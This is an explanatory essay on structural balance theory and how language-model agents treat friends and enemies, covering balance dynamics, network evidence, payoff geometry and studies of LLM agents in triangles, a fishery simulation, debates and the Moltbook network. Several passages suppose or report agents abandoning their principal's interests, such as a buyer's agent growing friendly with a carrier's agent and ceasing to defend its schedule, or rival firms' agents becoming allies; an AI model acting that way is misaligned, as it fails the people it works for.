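If a number starts at λ and grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time t is λ/(1 − λt), so a positive number reaches infinity at time 1/λ. Marvel and colleagues showed that the whole table behaves like a set of such numbers. They split it into independent patterns (eigenvectors), each of which gives every agent a value and has a strength λ (its eigenvalue). The pattern with the largest positive λ reaches infinity first, and by then the others are negligible by comparison. Two agents end up friends if their values in that pattern have the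 same sign, and enemies otherwise. The agents always form one or two camps, as long as the largest λ is positive and belongs to only one pattern, and that pattern gives no agent a value of exactly zero.

If the initial attitudes are random, the probability that all this holds approaches 1 as the group grows. In a large group, the outcome depends on the average initial attitude, provided the attitudes are spread evenly around that average. If the average is above zero, almost everybody ends up in one camp of friends. If it is zero or below, the group splits into two hostile camps of equal size. A small difference in the initial average can therefore change the outcome.

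We can also apply the model to the delivery agents by setting their initial attitudes to their payoff correlations, which are 0.58 between the seller and each of the others and −0.33 between the buyer and the carrier. We set each agent's attitude to itself to zero. Because the seller is friendly towards both, the buyer and the carrier become less hostile to each other. Their attitude reaches zero at t = 1 and then turns positive, and all three pairs' attitudes go to positive infinity at t = 1.5. But the payoffs haven't changed, so the buyer and the carrier still stand to lose 4 points to each other over the schedule. A buyer's agent whose attitude changed in this way might stop defending its principal's schedule because it had become so friendly with the carrier's agent.

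Infinite friendship is unrealistic, so later versions of the model usually multiply the rate of change by 1 − x², which keeps every attitude x between −1 and 1. Other changes to the model affect the outcome more, and Vaccario and colleagues describe several that matter for software agents.

A model can let A's attitude to C differ from C's attitude to A. A can then learn about C by asking other agents what they think of C, as with the recommendations in the previous section, or by asking C what it thinks of the others. Traag and colleagues found that asking C generally leads to balance, while asking others about C generally doesn't and can produce groups whose relations are one-sided. Adding even a weak tendency to return another agent's attitude makes attitudes mutual again, and the network then usually becomes balanced. Agents that rely on recommendations therefore need not split into two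 camps, unless they also answer hostility with hostility.

Another change is to let attitudes fade. In a version by Goto and colleagues, every relation drifts back towards neutral at a rate β, while third parties keep pushing it. If initial attitudes average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, a simplified calculation gives a critical group size of

$$N_c=\left(\frac{\beta}{2\sigma}\right)^2$$

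In the model, groups above a certain size split into camps, while smaller ones forget their quarrels. If β is ten times σ, the limit is 25 agents, and doubling the rate of forgetting raises it to 100. If the model describes software agents well, a platform could avoid camps by making its agents forget faster or by keeping its groups small, but no experiment has established that the model applies to such agents.

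### Do real networks fit?

A count of balanced triangles means little by itself. On Epinions, the review site that Guha and colleagues studied, about 85% of links were positive. Assigning the same signs to links at random would still make 67% of triangles balanced, mostly because all three links would happen to be positive. Researchers therefore compare the real network with randomised copies, and the result depends on which features of the real network the copies keep.

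In data from the online game Pardus, balanced triangles were more common than in 1,000 copies of the network with reshuffled signs, and unbalanced ones were rarer. Leskovec and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on three websites. On Epinions and Wikipedia, only triangles with exactly one negative tie were rarer than expected, which fits Davis's weaker theory. The results for Slashdot, a technology news site, were mixed.

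But reshuffling every sign in the network treats all users as equally friendly. Suppose a few quarrelsome users account for most of the minuses. When three of them are connected, their triangle is likely to have three minuses, even if none of them cares what the others think of anyone else. Gallo and colleagues, and separately Hao and Kovács, compared social networks with copies that roughly preserve each user's share of positive links. Triangles with three minuses were rarer in the real networks than in these copies, which supports the stricter theory. So whether the evidence supports "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" can depend on the choice of comparison.

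Results can depend even on how researchers count triangles. Two studies that reshuffled the signs of the Slashdot network reached opposite conclusions about two of the four kinds of triangle. Vaccario and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the studies counted pairs of users who had rated each other. Counting such a pair as two links gives 1,508,105 triangles, and counting it as one gives 579,565.

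Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence for balance is strongest for individual triangles and weakest for whole systems, and they describe most of the evidence about its effects as correlational. Alliances and rivalries between states don't move steadily towards two blocs, and how well they fit the theory varies by period. An agent could therefore use a triangle as a weak clue about a relation it hasn't observed, but it would be rash to assume that everybody belongs to one of two camps.

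The rules are also an imperfect way to decide whom to trust. Meng and colleagues compared the best possible inference with the simple rule of multiplying the signs along the shortest path to an unknown user. The rule gives the best answer in a tree-shaped network, but it loses accuracy when several overlapping paths lead to the same user, which is common in a busy marketplace.

A small error can also make a network look much more hostile than it is. Suppose two agents have six acquaintances in common and all eight get on, but the record wrongly lists the two agents as enemies. All six triangles that contain their link are then unbalanced, although correcting that one sign would balance them all. The *frustration index*, the smallest number of sign changes needed to balance the network, is therefore 1. An agent that finds many unbalanced triangles should check whether they share a link before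 concluding that the group is full of conflict.

### Status instead of friendship

Heider's rules suit mutual relations, but a positive link can also express respect, which is often one-sided. In *status theory*, A gives B a plus if A ranks B above itself and a minus if A ranks B below itself.

If A gives B a plus and B gives C a plus, both theories predict that A will give C a plus. If C then rates A, balance theory predicts a plus because they should be friends, while status theory predicts a minus because C ranks above B, who ranks above A. If A gives B a minus and B gives C a minus, balance theory predicts that A will give C a plus, as the enemy of an enemy. Status theory predicts a minus because C ranks lowest of the three. Guha and colleagues' additive treatment of distrust also predicts a minus.

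The right theory for a group of agents depends on what their links mean. If coding agents use pluses and minuses to mark which others they would allow to review their work, a chain of minuses probably leads to worse and worse reviewers. The same chain might lead back to an ally if the marks show whose instructions are compatible with their own.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter for one-way links. Vaccario and colleagues list status among the explanations that researchers can test against balance using statistical models. When researchers test several explanations together, balance is usually among the strongest, along with people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. But researchers disagree on what balance should mean when links have a direction. Hao and colleagues found patterns in large online networks that fit two directed versions of the strict theory. Gallo and colleagues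 studied pairs of users who had rated each other and found that balance explained the patterns consistently only under a looser definition.

### The angle between two agents' interests

Heider's rules describe attitudes. Whether they also hold for interests can be worked out with elementary geometry, without data about agents. If we list an agent's payoffs over all the outcomes and subtract their average from each, we can treat the list as an arrow. The correlation between two agents' payoffs is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle is 0° when their interests agree completely, 90° when they are unrelated, and 180° when they are completely opposed. In these terms, two agents are friends if the angle is below 90° and enemies if it is above 90°.

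The angle between A and C can't be larger than the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C, just as a direct route can't be longer than a detour. So if A and C are both friends of B, they are certain to be friends with each other only if those two angles add up to less than 90°. If the angles add up to more, A and C may be enemies.

| Correlation of B with A and with C | Each angle | Largest angle between A and C | Lowest correlation of A and C |
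|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 36.4° | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 73.7° | 0.28 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 90° | 0 |
| 0.58 | 54.7° | 109.5° | −0.33 |
| 0.30 | 72.5° | 145.1° | −0.82 |

The fourth row describes the delivery agents, with the seller as B. The correlation between the buyer and the carrier is the lowest possible given their correlations with the seller. A long enough chain loses the guarantee even when every link is strong. If each agent's correlation with the next is 0.95, the angle between the first and last agents is at most 72.8° after four links, but it can slightly exceed 90° after five.

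If A and C are both enemies of B, imagine an agent whose interests are exactly opposed to B's. If the angle between A and B is 150°, A is 30° from this imaginary agent. In general, each one's angle with the imaginary agent is 180° minus its angle with B, so the angle between A and C is at most 360° minus the sum of their angles with B. This guarantees that A and C are less than 90° apart only if their angles with B add up to more than 270°. If those angles are equal, each must exceed 135°, which means a correlation below −0.71. Two opponents of B that are less opposed to it than that may also be opponents of each other.

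A formula covers all four of Heider's rules and shows what they leave out:

$$r_{AC}=r_{AB}\,r_{BC}+s\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

The first term has the sign that Heider's rules expect. The second concerns what B's interests can't account for. Split A's payoffs into a part that rises or falls in proportion to B's and a leftover part, and do the same for C. Then s is the correlation between the two leftover parts, and it can be anything from −1 to 1. Whatever s is, the first term is sure to decide the sign if

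$$r_{AB}^2+r_{BC}^2>1$$

For the buyer and the carrier, the squares add up to only 0.67. The first term is 0.33 and the square root is 0.67, so a result of −0.33 requires s to be −1. The leftover part is their dispute over the schedule, where they want opposite things. The seller has no stake in the schedule, so its good relations with both give no information about that dispute.

The rule can be a reasonable guess even where it isn't certain. If the leftover parts were unrelated, the correlation between buyer and carrier would be 0.33. With these figures and four outcomes, if the leftover parts were equally likely to point in any direction, a friend of a friend would be a friend two times in three. An agent might use such a guess to choose whom to contact first, but not to decide whom to tell its highest price.

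The rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend often fails in competitions with several contestants. Suppose each of Anthropic's three coding agents gets 1 point if the backend ends up in its own language and 0 otherwise. Every pair then has a correlation of −0.5, an angle of 120°, so each agent's enemy's enemy is also its enemy. If ten carriers compete for one job in the same way, each pair has a correlation of only −0.11. The correlations in a group of n agents can't average less than −1/(n − 1), so the members of a large group can't all be strongly opposed to one another. A network that records only signs would still mark all 45 pairs of carriers as enemies, with the same minus sign as two agents whose interests are completely opposed.

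### Allies defined by a shared opponent

Joinet and Olarte (2026), in *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory*, start from opposition alone and derive the friendships. They record only who attacks whom, where "attack" can also mean disagreeing or being an enemy. They call the relation *collusive* if any two agents that share one target share all their targets. In symbols, with xRy for "x attacks y":

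$$xRy,\quad xRz,\quad wRy\;\Rightarrow\; wRz$$

The same definition works for friendship if we replace targets with friends. Joinet and Olarte prove that a network in which every pair is either friends or enemies is balanced in the strict sense exactly when both relations are collusive, and balanced in Davis's weaker sense exactly when friendship is collusive.

Part of the proof rules out two arrangements of three agents. Suppose first that x, y and z are all enemies of one another. Then x and y share the target z, and y attacks x, so x would have to attack itself, which the definition of an enemy rules out. Now suppose x and y are both friends of z but enemies of each other. Joinet and Olarte count every agent as its own friend, so x is a friend of x. Since x and y share the friend z, collusion requires y to be a friend of x too, which contradicts the assumption that they are enemies.

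The method also covers attacks that go only one way, which the classical theorem doesn't. Suppose agent 1 attacks agent 2, agent 2 attacks agent 3, and agent 3 attacks agent 1. No two agents share a target, so the relation is collusive, and each agent forms its own group. More generally, if a relation is collusive, and if every agent attacks and is attacked by someone but never attacks itself, then the agents fall into groups whose members have exactly the same targets and don't attack each other.

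Agents with a common enemy don't always make good allies. Joinet and Olarte say that x *protects* z if x attacks everyone who attacks z. In a circle of three agents, where each attacks the next, agent 1 protects agent 3 by attacking agent 2, but agent 3 still attacks agent 1. Under this definition, every agent also protects any agent that nobody attacks. Joinet and Olarte offer a stricter definition that excludes such cases. Software that looked for allies this way would need the stricter definition, because otherwise it would find protectors for every newcomer that nobody had attacked yet.

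The theorems hold if agents share all their targets, but they don't establish that agents do. This is a strong assumption where interests only partly overlap. Suppose two buyers both oppose the carrier over the schedule, but only one still opposes the seller, because the other has already agreed on a price. The ten carriers also violate the assumption. Carriers 1 and 2 both oppose carrier 3, but carrier 1 also opposes carrier 2, so carrier 2 would have to oppose itself to share all of carrier 1's targets.

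### When signs are a fair summary

Signs describe interests well when a single dispute outweighs everything else. Marvel and colleagues mention companies that compete to establish a technical standard. Suppose every firm's payoffs correlate with the success of one standard at above 0.71, or at below −0.71 if the firm backs the other. Each firm's arrow is then within 45° of one of two opposite directions. Firms on the same side are less than 90° apart and firms on different sides are more than 90° apart, so the signs form two camps, however many firms there are. A correlation of 0.71 means that the dispute accounts for half of the variation in a firm's payoffs, so an agent can rely on the two camps if the dispute accounts for more than half for everyone.

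Even in that case, firms on the same side may have little else in common. If two firms' interests each have a correlation of 0.75 with the success of their standard, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.125. The firms' agents could sensibly work together to promote the standard and still treat each other as competitors on price.

Without one dominant dispute, Heider's rules can lead an agent to treat another as an enemy when the two have no conflict. The delivery agents' triangle is unbalanced because it has two pluses and a minus. If the buyer's agent follows the rule that a friend of an enemy is an enemy, it marks the seller as an enemy for getting on with the carrier and breaks off the talks. If the deal would have been on the buyer's schedule, the buyer and the seller each lose 4 points, even though the table shows no conflict between them. Balancing the triangle by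 treating the carrier as a friend instead could lead the buyer to give up its schedule. The triangle doesn't need to be balanced, because the seller can have good relations with two parties that disagree with each other.

Filling in missing signs can create false enemies even faster. Suppose a marketplace has two rival camps of 50 agents each, and a newcomer has worked well with one agent. Software that completes the network by Heider's rules will give the newcomer 49 more friends and 50 enemies, though it may have no shared or conflicting interests with many of them. Studies of states face a similar problem. Most pairs of states have neither an alliance nor an open conflict, and Vaccario and colleagues argue that treating these neutral relations as missing information can discard an important part of the network.

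Neutral agents are also useful as judges. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study how to choose one member of a group for a cash grant when only the members know who is needy. Each member most wants the grant for itself, then for a friend, then for someone it is impartial towards, and least of all for an enemy. If the organiser knows who is impartial towards whom, it can count only impartial members' reports, so nobody gains by lying. Bloch and colleagues prove that this always selects a needy member, if there is one, as long as every two members have someone who is impartial towards both. They also give a method that uses reports from enemies, which requires every two members to share an enemy. Neither condition holds in a marketplace that sorts all its agents into two hostile camps, because nobody is impartial and two agents from opposite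 camps have no enemy in common.

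## How language-model agents behave when given friends and enemies

According to Heider's rules, people treat a friend's enemy as an enemy and an enemy's enemy as a friend. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might follow the same rules, or they might only repeat them from textbooks. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by writing friendships and enmities into agents' prompts. A company could do the same with its own agents, for instance by giving each one a file of notes on the agents it has met.

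### Three agents that know who likes whom

In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) put three copies of one model in a group. Each agent began with a positive or negative tie to each of the other two, and A's tie to B could differ from B's tie to A. These six ties give 2⁶ = 64 starting patterns. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times for ten rounds, and in each round all the agents reconsidered all their ties at once.

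When agent A reconsidered its tie to B, its prompt contained three facts. Under the first update rule, *homophily*, these were A's tie to B, B's tie to C and A's tie to C. Under the second, *influence*, the third fact was C's tie to A instead. The paper's main text describes this swap a little differently from its published prompts. A then had to say whether its new tie to B would be negative or positive, and why. Some versions of the prompt called the tie a "relationship", others an "appraisal" or an "opinion".

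A run counted as balanced if, at the end, the two agents in every pair had the same tie to each other and the triangle fitted Heider's rules or Davis's weaker version, which also allows three mutual enemies. These are the percentages of balanced runs:

| Wording and rule | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.6 | 5.6 | refused to answer |
| Relationship, influence | 87.5 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
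| Appraisal, homophily | 100 | 44.2 | 23.4 |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.7 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.8 | 98.4 | 10.9 |
| Opinion, influence | 26.9 | 56.3 | 7.8 |

Choosing all six signs by coin toss would produce a balanced triangle in 5 of 64 cases, or 7.8%. Mistral did no better than chance in two settings. Llama 3 8B did worse than chance in one setting, where it must have made even the triangles that started balanced unbalanced.

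The table also rests on less evidence than 640 runs per cell would suggest. Cisneros-Velarde set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time, and 13 of the 17 percentages are multiples of 1/64. The ten runs from each starting pattern therefore probably ended the same way in most cases.

Some of the balance was also temporary. After ten rounds, 84% of the triangles that began balanced were unchanged with Mistral, 47% with Llama 3 70B and 17% with Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B was still changing signs during the last five rounds in about half of all its runs, so its results depend partly on when the experiment stopped.

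Group size also changed the results. With the word "relationship" and the homophily rule, Llama 3 70B balanced about three-quarters of its triangles but none of its groups of six or ten agents. Llama 3 8B balanced hardly any triangles but balanced all ten groups of six and all ten groups of ten, always in the weaker sense of balance. Results for three agents are therefore a poor guide to how much larger groups would behave.

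### A disposition or a response to the prompt?

Under homophily, Llama 3 70B balanced its friendships in every run when the prompt said "appraisal" and in fewer than one in five when it said "opinion". For Llama 3 8B, the same change of word more than doubled the share of balanced runs. Near-synonyms in the prompt shouldn't matter this much if a model had a general disposition to balance its friendships.

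Some of the models' explanations also used language from the psychology behind the theory. Heider's followers explain balance as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. In the setting where it always reached balance, Llama 3 70B used the word "dissonance" in 13.8% of its explanations. The term "social balance" appeared in only three of its 230,400 explanations across all settings. But an explanation that a model writes after choosing a sign doesn't prove why it chose that sign.

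General friendliness could produce much of the balance without any reasoning about third parties. Three mutual friends form a balanced triangle, so an agent that answers "positive" to everything will score 100%. Even if each of the six ties is positive only 84% of the time, independently of the others, all six will be positive in 0.84⁶, or 35%, of cases. The balanced triangles of both Llama models were overwhelmingly three mutual friends, while Mistral's were most often three mutual enemies. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that safety training may have made the Llama models friendlier.

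Friendliness can't explain all the results. In the runs with "opinion" and homophily, Llama 3 70B reached the various balanced patterns, including those with two camps, about equally often, but fewer than one in five of these runs ended balanced at all. A better test would hold A's tie to B fixed, change only what B thinks of C, and count how often A's answer changes.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a replication in which nobody told the agents who liked whom. The replication was part of an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, and the paper's title abbreviates six requirements for using such simulations to support claims about people. The agents all ran on Llama 3 70B and had names, different personalities and memories of earlier rounds. They talked to one another, worked out from the conversation how the others got on, and described their own views in free text.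 A simple program then scored the tone of each description as a plus or a minus.

The share of balanced runs fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, a drop of 26.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.0 to 31.6). An agent that was friends with two enemies usually remarked on the awkwardness but kept both friendships. Keeping both would suit the seller's agent in the delivery example.

According to *The PIMMUR Principles*, the models move toward balance when a prompt supplies the template, not of their own accord. A breakdown of the changes supports this only in part. Making the agents talk had almost no effect on its own. The share of balanced runs was 14 points lower in the version that added personalities, and 26 points lower in the version that also hid the theory from the agents. If these steps were cumulative, as the total suggests, about half of the fall came from giving the agents different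 personalities, which has nothing to do with recognising a theory.

The starting figure of 60.73% is also doubtful. The replication supposedly used only the homophily rule, but 60.73% is exactly the average of all six results for Llama 3 70B in the original study, three of which used the influence rule. The homophily results alone ranged from 18.75% in the "opinion" version to 100% in the "appraisal" version, so 34.4% would be nearly double the first or a fall of two-thirds from the second. The scoring method had also changed, and a program that scores tone may record a politely worded dislike as a friendship.

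The audit also tested whether six recent models could identify the purpose of each of the 576 simulations from its instructions. They were right 65.2% of the time, and all six recognised the balance experiment. Because these models are much newer than Llama 3, this is better evidence that the experiment would be hard to repeat today than that Llama 3 recognised it.

The two studies give little evidence that the agents generally tend towards balance. The original result seems to come mainly from a prompt that listed the signs and asked for another one, with some help from the agents' general friendliness. This matters most for anyone using the agents as stand-ins for people, and *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies of how groups of machines behave. A firm that labels other agents as friends and enemies in its agent's notes would nearly recreate the original prompt. The agent's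 next label would then probably depend on those already listed, and perhaps on whether the file is headed "appraisals" or "opinions".

### Friends and enemies at a fishery

The agents in those experiments revised their ties but did not otherwise use them. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) fixed the ties and examined how they changed the agents' work. They added a few sentences to each agent's system prompt that gave every pair of agents a score of −1 or 1 and told the agent to consider these relations in all its decisions. Every score was mutual and visible to all agents.

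Each score had one of three meanings. *Attitude* was how favourably an agent regarded another, from hostility to affection. *Trust* was how much it believed the other's statements. *Influence* was how it responded to the other's proposals, and a negative score meant that it should oppose them. The scores were not based on past behaviour, unlike the trust that agents in the password game formed from a record of right and wrong answers.

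The first task was a simulated fishery called GovSim. The agents share a stock of fish that can't exceed 100. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch, then learns what the others caught and talks with them. The remaining fish double before the next month, so the group can take half the stock every month without shrinking it. If three agents take 20 each from a full stock, the remaining 40 fish become 80. If they take 20 each again the next month, the remaining 20 become 40, which is too few for a third catch of 60. The simulation ends after twelve months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5.

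Shen and colleagues combined five measures, such as how long the stock lasted and how often agents took too much, into a score out of 100. The table shows how much higher the score was when all three agents had positive relations than when all had negative ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 (80.8 to 82.2) | +80.7 (79.5 to 82.1) | +82.2 (81.6 to 82.8) |
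| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 (43.2 to 81.5) | +39.0 (10.1 to 67.7) | +78.1 (76.7 to 81.1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36.8 (7.7 to 65.7) | +36.5 (7.8 to 65.4) | +38.1 (8.8 to 67.1) |
| Qwen 3 32B | +24.7 (−13.7 to 63.4) | +50.2 (21.8 to 78.4) | −21.1 (−52.3 to 15.8) |

Ten of the twelve intervals lie entirely above zero, so the effect is clear for most models, though its size varies widely. Each condition had only five runs. The intervals for GPT-4.1 are narrow because the five runs came out nearly alike, and resampling those runs can't reveal a rare outcome that didn't occur in them.

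The labels changed nothing about the fish or the agents' payoffs. All the agents shared an interest in keeping the stock alive, but negative labels usually led them to act against that interest. An agent that wrongly records another as an enemy may therefore damage its own principal's interests.

To decide whether to tell agents that everyone is a friend, operators need to compare friendly labels with prompts that don't mention relations, not just with hostile labels. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly labels as with none. The gap of about 80 points between its scores with friendly and hostile labels in groups of three is therefore probably due more to harm from hostile labels than to help from friendly ones. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen sometimes scored higher with friendly labels than with none, and sometimes lower.

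Llama 3.3's score often rose, but the amount depended on which pairs of agents had a label. With positive influence, it rose by 41.0 points when the labels formed a chain from the first agent to the fifth, by 27.2 when they linked one agent to the four others, and by 0.3 when they formed a tree. All five agents could hear each other in every case, and each arrangement had four labels, so the number of friendly labels does not explain the difference.

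Shen and colleagues also tried mixtures of positive and negative labels. With three agents, changing the labels from negative to positive one at a time makes the triangle alternate between unbalanced and balanced under Heider's strict rules. If balance mattered, scores should rise and fall instead of rising steadily. Scores generally rose, though in several cases they fell partway through. Those drops may be a small effect of balance, but with five runs for each pattern they could easily be chance.

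### More agreement, more wrong answers

Coordination usually helps agents that share a fishery, but agents debating a question with a right answer can agree on a wrong one. Shen and colleagues tested two teams, each with three different models. The models answered questions independently, then revised their answers twice after seeing their teammates' responses. One team had small GPT models, and the other had models with openly available weights, including Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions with no right answers, and from the MMLU-Pro and GPQA tests.

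On the opinion questions, both teams reached unanimity more often with positive labels than with negative ones. Positive labels led to unanimity more often than no labels only for the open-weight team, and only when the labels concerned attitude or trust. The GPT team reached unanimity less often with any kind of positive label than with no labels.

On the questions with right answers, friendly labels lowered the accuracy of the final majority vote in 10 of 12 comparisons with unlabelled teams. They made no difference in one comparison and raised it in the other.

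The open-weight team's results on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions show how this can happen. They cover only questions on which the agents disagreed at first, and compare negative influence labels with positive ones:

| Outcome | All negative | All positive | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree at the end | 33.8% | 76.9% | +43.1 (37.8 to 48.2) |
| Share of those agreements that are right | 66.9% | 58.4% | −8.5 (−15.8 to −1.0) |
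| All three agree on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% | +20.8 (16.3 to 25.3) |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the rate of correct agreements, which rose from about 22.6% to 44.9%. Positive labels added roughly 22 correct agreements and 21 wrong ones for every 100 disputed questions, so unanimity became much weaker evidence of accuracy. The set of disputed questions differed slightly between the two conditions because the labels also affected the agents' first answers.

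A lone agent with the right answer seldom persuaded the others. When two agents began with the same wrong answer, the whole team agreed on the right one in 4.4% of cases with negative labels and 4.8% with positive ones. Teams also rarely went from a correct majority to a wrong consensus (2.8% and 1.9%). So most of the additional agreement must have come from dissenters who joined the majority, or from teams that began with three different answers.

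This resembles Anthropic's test in which facts were scattered among group members, and those who held important information gave way to the majority or kept quiet. But hostile labels don't fix the problem. Compared with no labels, they reduced the open-weight team's rate of agreement on MMLU-Pro by 41% to 54% and its accuracy by 7% to 14%.

The influence labels still affected agreement when their statements were reworded or reordered. On 100 of the questions, positive labels raised agreement by 31.9 points with the original text, 39.6 with a paraphrase and 43.3 with the same statements in another order. All three confidence intervals excluded zero. This is better evidence than that from the balance experiment, in which changing one word could reverse the result, but it comes from one team and one kind of label. All the models in the study also have newer successors, which may respond differently.

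### Stating neutrality and saying nothing

Shen and colleagues found that the difference between a neutral agent and an unknown one matters even when it is only a few sentences in a prompt. In one condition they gave every pair a score of 0, and in another they left out the sentences about relations.

In the three-agent fishery, stated neutrality lowered the score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and label, all except GPT-4.1 under neutral attitude. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, it lowered both agreement and accuracy in all 12 comparisons. On the opinion questions, neutral attitude and neutral trust made both teams agree more often than no label did, while neutral influence made them agree less often.

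There are at least two possible explanations. A chat model cooperates readily by default, so a score halfway between affection and hostility may make it less friendly towards the others than it would otherwise be. Or the extra sentences may cause the problem, whatever score they contain, by drawing the agent's attention away from the fishing task or physics question and towards relationships. Friendly labels also usually lowered accuracy on questions with right answers, which fits the second explanation. A useful control would be a block of text of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the agents' boats, with an instruction to consider it in every decision.

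Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that "neutral" is a harmless default. If a program stores attitudes as numbers, starts each stranger at 0, and writes that 0 into the agent's prompt, the prompt will present an unknown attitude as a known one and may make the agent worse at its job. The program should leave the line out until there is evidence of an attitude.

### Does a bad mood spread?

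The labels in these experiments never changed, but on a public network each agent reacts to what others have just written, so a hostile tone might spread. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, looked for this on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and comments. From an archive compiled by other researchers, they took 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments written between 27 January and 6 May 2026. They used a language model trained on tweets to classify each text as negative, neutral or positive. On 300 texts that people had also labelled, this classifier was right 84% of the time, compared with 39% to 62% for the three alternatives they tried.

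Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Only 8% of posts were negative, but they received 24% of all comments.

The replies were usually not negative themselves. The table shows the tone of replies to each kind of post and comment. The last row shows the tone of replies to negative items after the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of all replies.

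| Tone of the original | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Neutral replies to negative items are almost twice as common as negative ones (first row). But shuffled replies are neutral just as often (last row), because most replies on Moltbook are neutral. The 53.4% is therefore no evidence for Ben Chaabane and colleagues' conclusion that agents tend to neutralise negativity.

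The share of negative replies to negative items was 10 percentage points higher than shuffling would produce, and the share of positive replies was 10 points lower. Tone carried over from an item to its replies, but not strongly enough to make most replies to negative items negative. It carried over more for positive items, whose replies were positive 45.1% of the time, about 18 points above the shuffled rate.

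This effect would fade quickly along a chain of replies if each reply depended only on the tone of the item it answered. The first reply is negative 29.7% of the time after a negative start and 11.3% after a positive one, a gap of 18 points. Multiplying the table's first three rows by themselves gives the figures for the second reply, which are 20.0% and 16.0%, a gap of 4 points. An agent that remembered the whole conversation might react for longer.

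*MoltNet* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared Moltbook with the human discussion site Reddit. Agents' confrontational comments most often got no reply. The replies they did get were mostly neutral, and further conflict was rare. Arguments on Reddit were more likely to escalate as replies accumulated. Ben chaabane and colleagues note, however, that a neutral reply may be helpful, evasive or merely bland.

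The evidence about Moltbook's overall mood is weaker. The average tone of a day's posts correlated at 0.55 with the tone of that day's comments and at 0.54 with the tone of the next day's comments. This gives no sign of a delayed effect but doesn't rule one out, because two series that both drift slowly over several months will be correlated at almost any short delay.

The network also did not recover quickly from its worst days. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone of posts was −0.079 on the tenth of days with the lowest tone and −0.071 three days later. It had returned less than a tenth of the way to the average for the whole period, 0.011. The worst day, 1 May, came only five days before the data end.

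### Contagion or the same reaction?

Even the 10 additional points of negative replies may not be contagion. One agent's tone has spread to another only if the second wrote something more negative than it would have if the first had written calmly. Two agents can also sound alike because they are discussing the same bad news, or because they run on similar models that react to it the same way.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two copies of a model never meet, but both read the same news, which is bad on half of all days. Each writes a negative post with a probability of 60% on a bad day and 10% on a good one. Overall, each is negative 35% of the time. But on days when the first copy is negative, the probability that the second is negative too is

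$$\frac{0.5\times0.6^2+0.5\times0.1^2}{0.35}\approx 0.53$$

The agents' tones agree 18 points above chance, even though neither agent influenced the other. Shuffling replies doesn't distinguish this agreement from contagion, because it separates each reply from both the topic and the tone of the original post.

A few very active accounts can have a similar effect. When Ben Chaabane and colleagues removed the most active 10% of agents, the share of negative replies to negative items fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. Much of the apparent carry-over may therefore come from the habits of a minority, such as agents that seek out complaints and reply with their own.

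To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter could show the same agent two versions of a post that report the same failed delivery, one angry and one calm. If the angry version gets angrier replies, tone alone affects the agent's immediate reaction. To find out whether the effect lasts, the experimenter would have to see how the agent then treats somebody else on an unrelated matter, and whether that treatment continues after its working memory has been cleared.

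The fishery raises the same problem for cooperation. All the agents in a team were copies of one model, and each received the whole list of labels. If all three fished sparingly, each may have been responding to its own prompt rather than to persuasion by another agent. In two sample runs, teams with friendly labels already behaved differently from teams with mixed labels in the first month, before the agents had communicated.

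Changing only one agent's prompt would separate the two effects. Suppose John's prompt makes him more cooperative, while Kate and Jack keep ordinary prompts. Kate and Jack choose their first month's catches before hearing from John, so those catches should match the ones in a team where all three have ordinary prompts. If they later take a smaller share of the stock than Kate and Jack do in the ordinary team, John's behavior must have caused the difference. The comparison has to use shares of the stock rather than numbers of fish, because John's restraint alone would leave more fish for the others to take.

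A smaller share could still have two explanations. John may have convinced the others that restraint is in their interest, or they may only be reciprocating his restraint, as in tit for tat. Moving Kate to a new group without John would help distinguish these, because an agent that only reciprocates has no reason to be generous to a partner that isn't. The experimenter should also repeat the test with Kate and Jack running on models from other developers, since a copy of John's model may find his arguments unusually convincing.

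## Loyalty to the principal and alliances between agents

The agents in the fishery had no principals, so they could cooperate without failing anyone they worked for. An agent that works for a buyer or a seller may not be free to do that. Whether another agent is its ally depends on how far the two principals' interests agree, how far each agent pursues its own principal's interests, and how far the agents' own goals agree. These can vary independently, so two firms can be rivals while their agents are allies.

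### Rival firms with friendly agents

We can write an agent's effective goal G, the goal that best predicts its choices, as a mixture of its principal's payoff P and something else, X:

$$G=wP+(1-w)X$$

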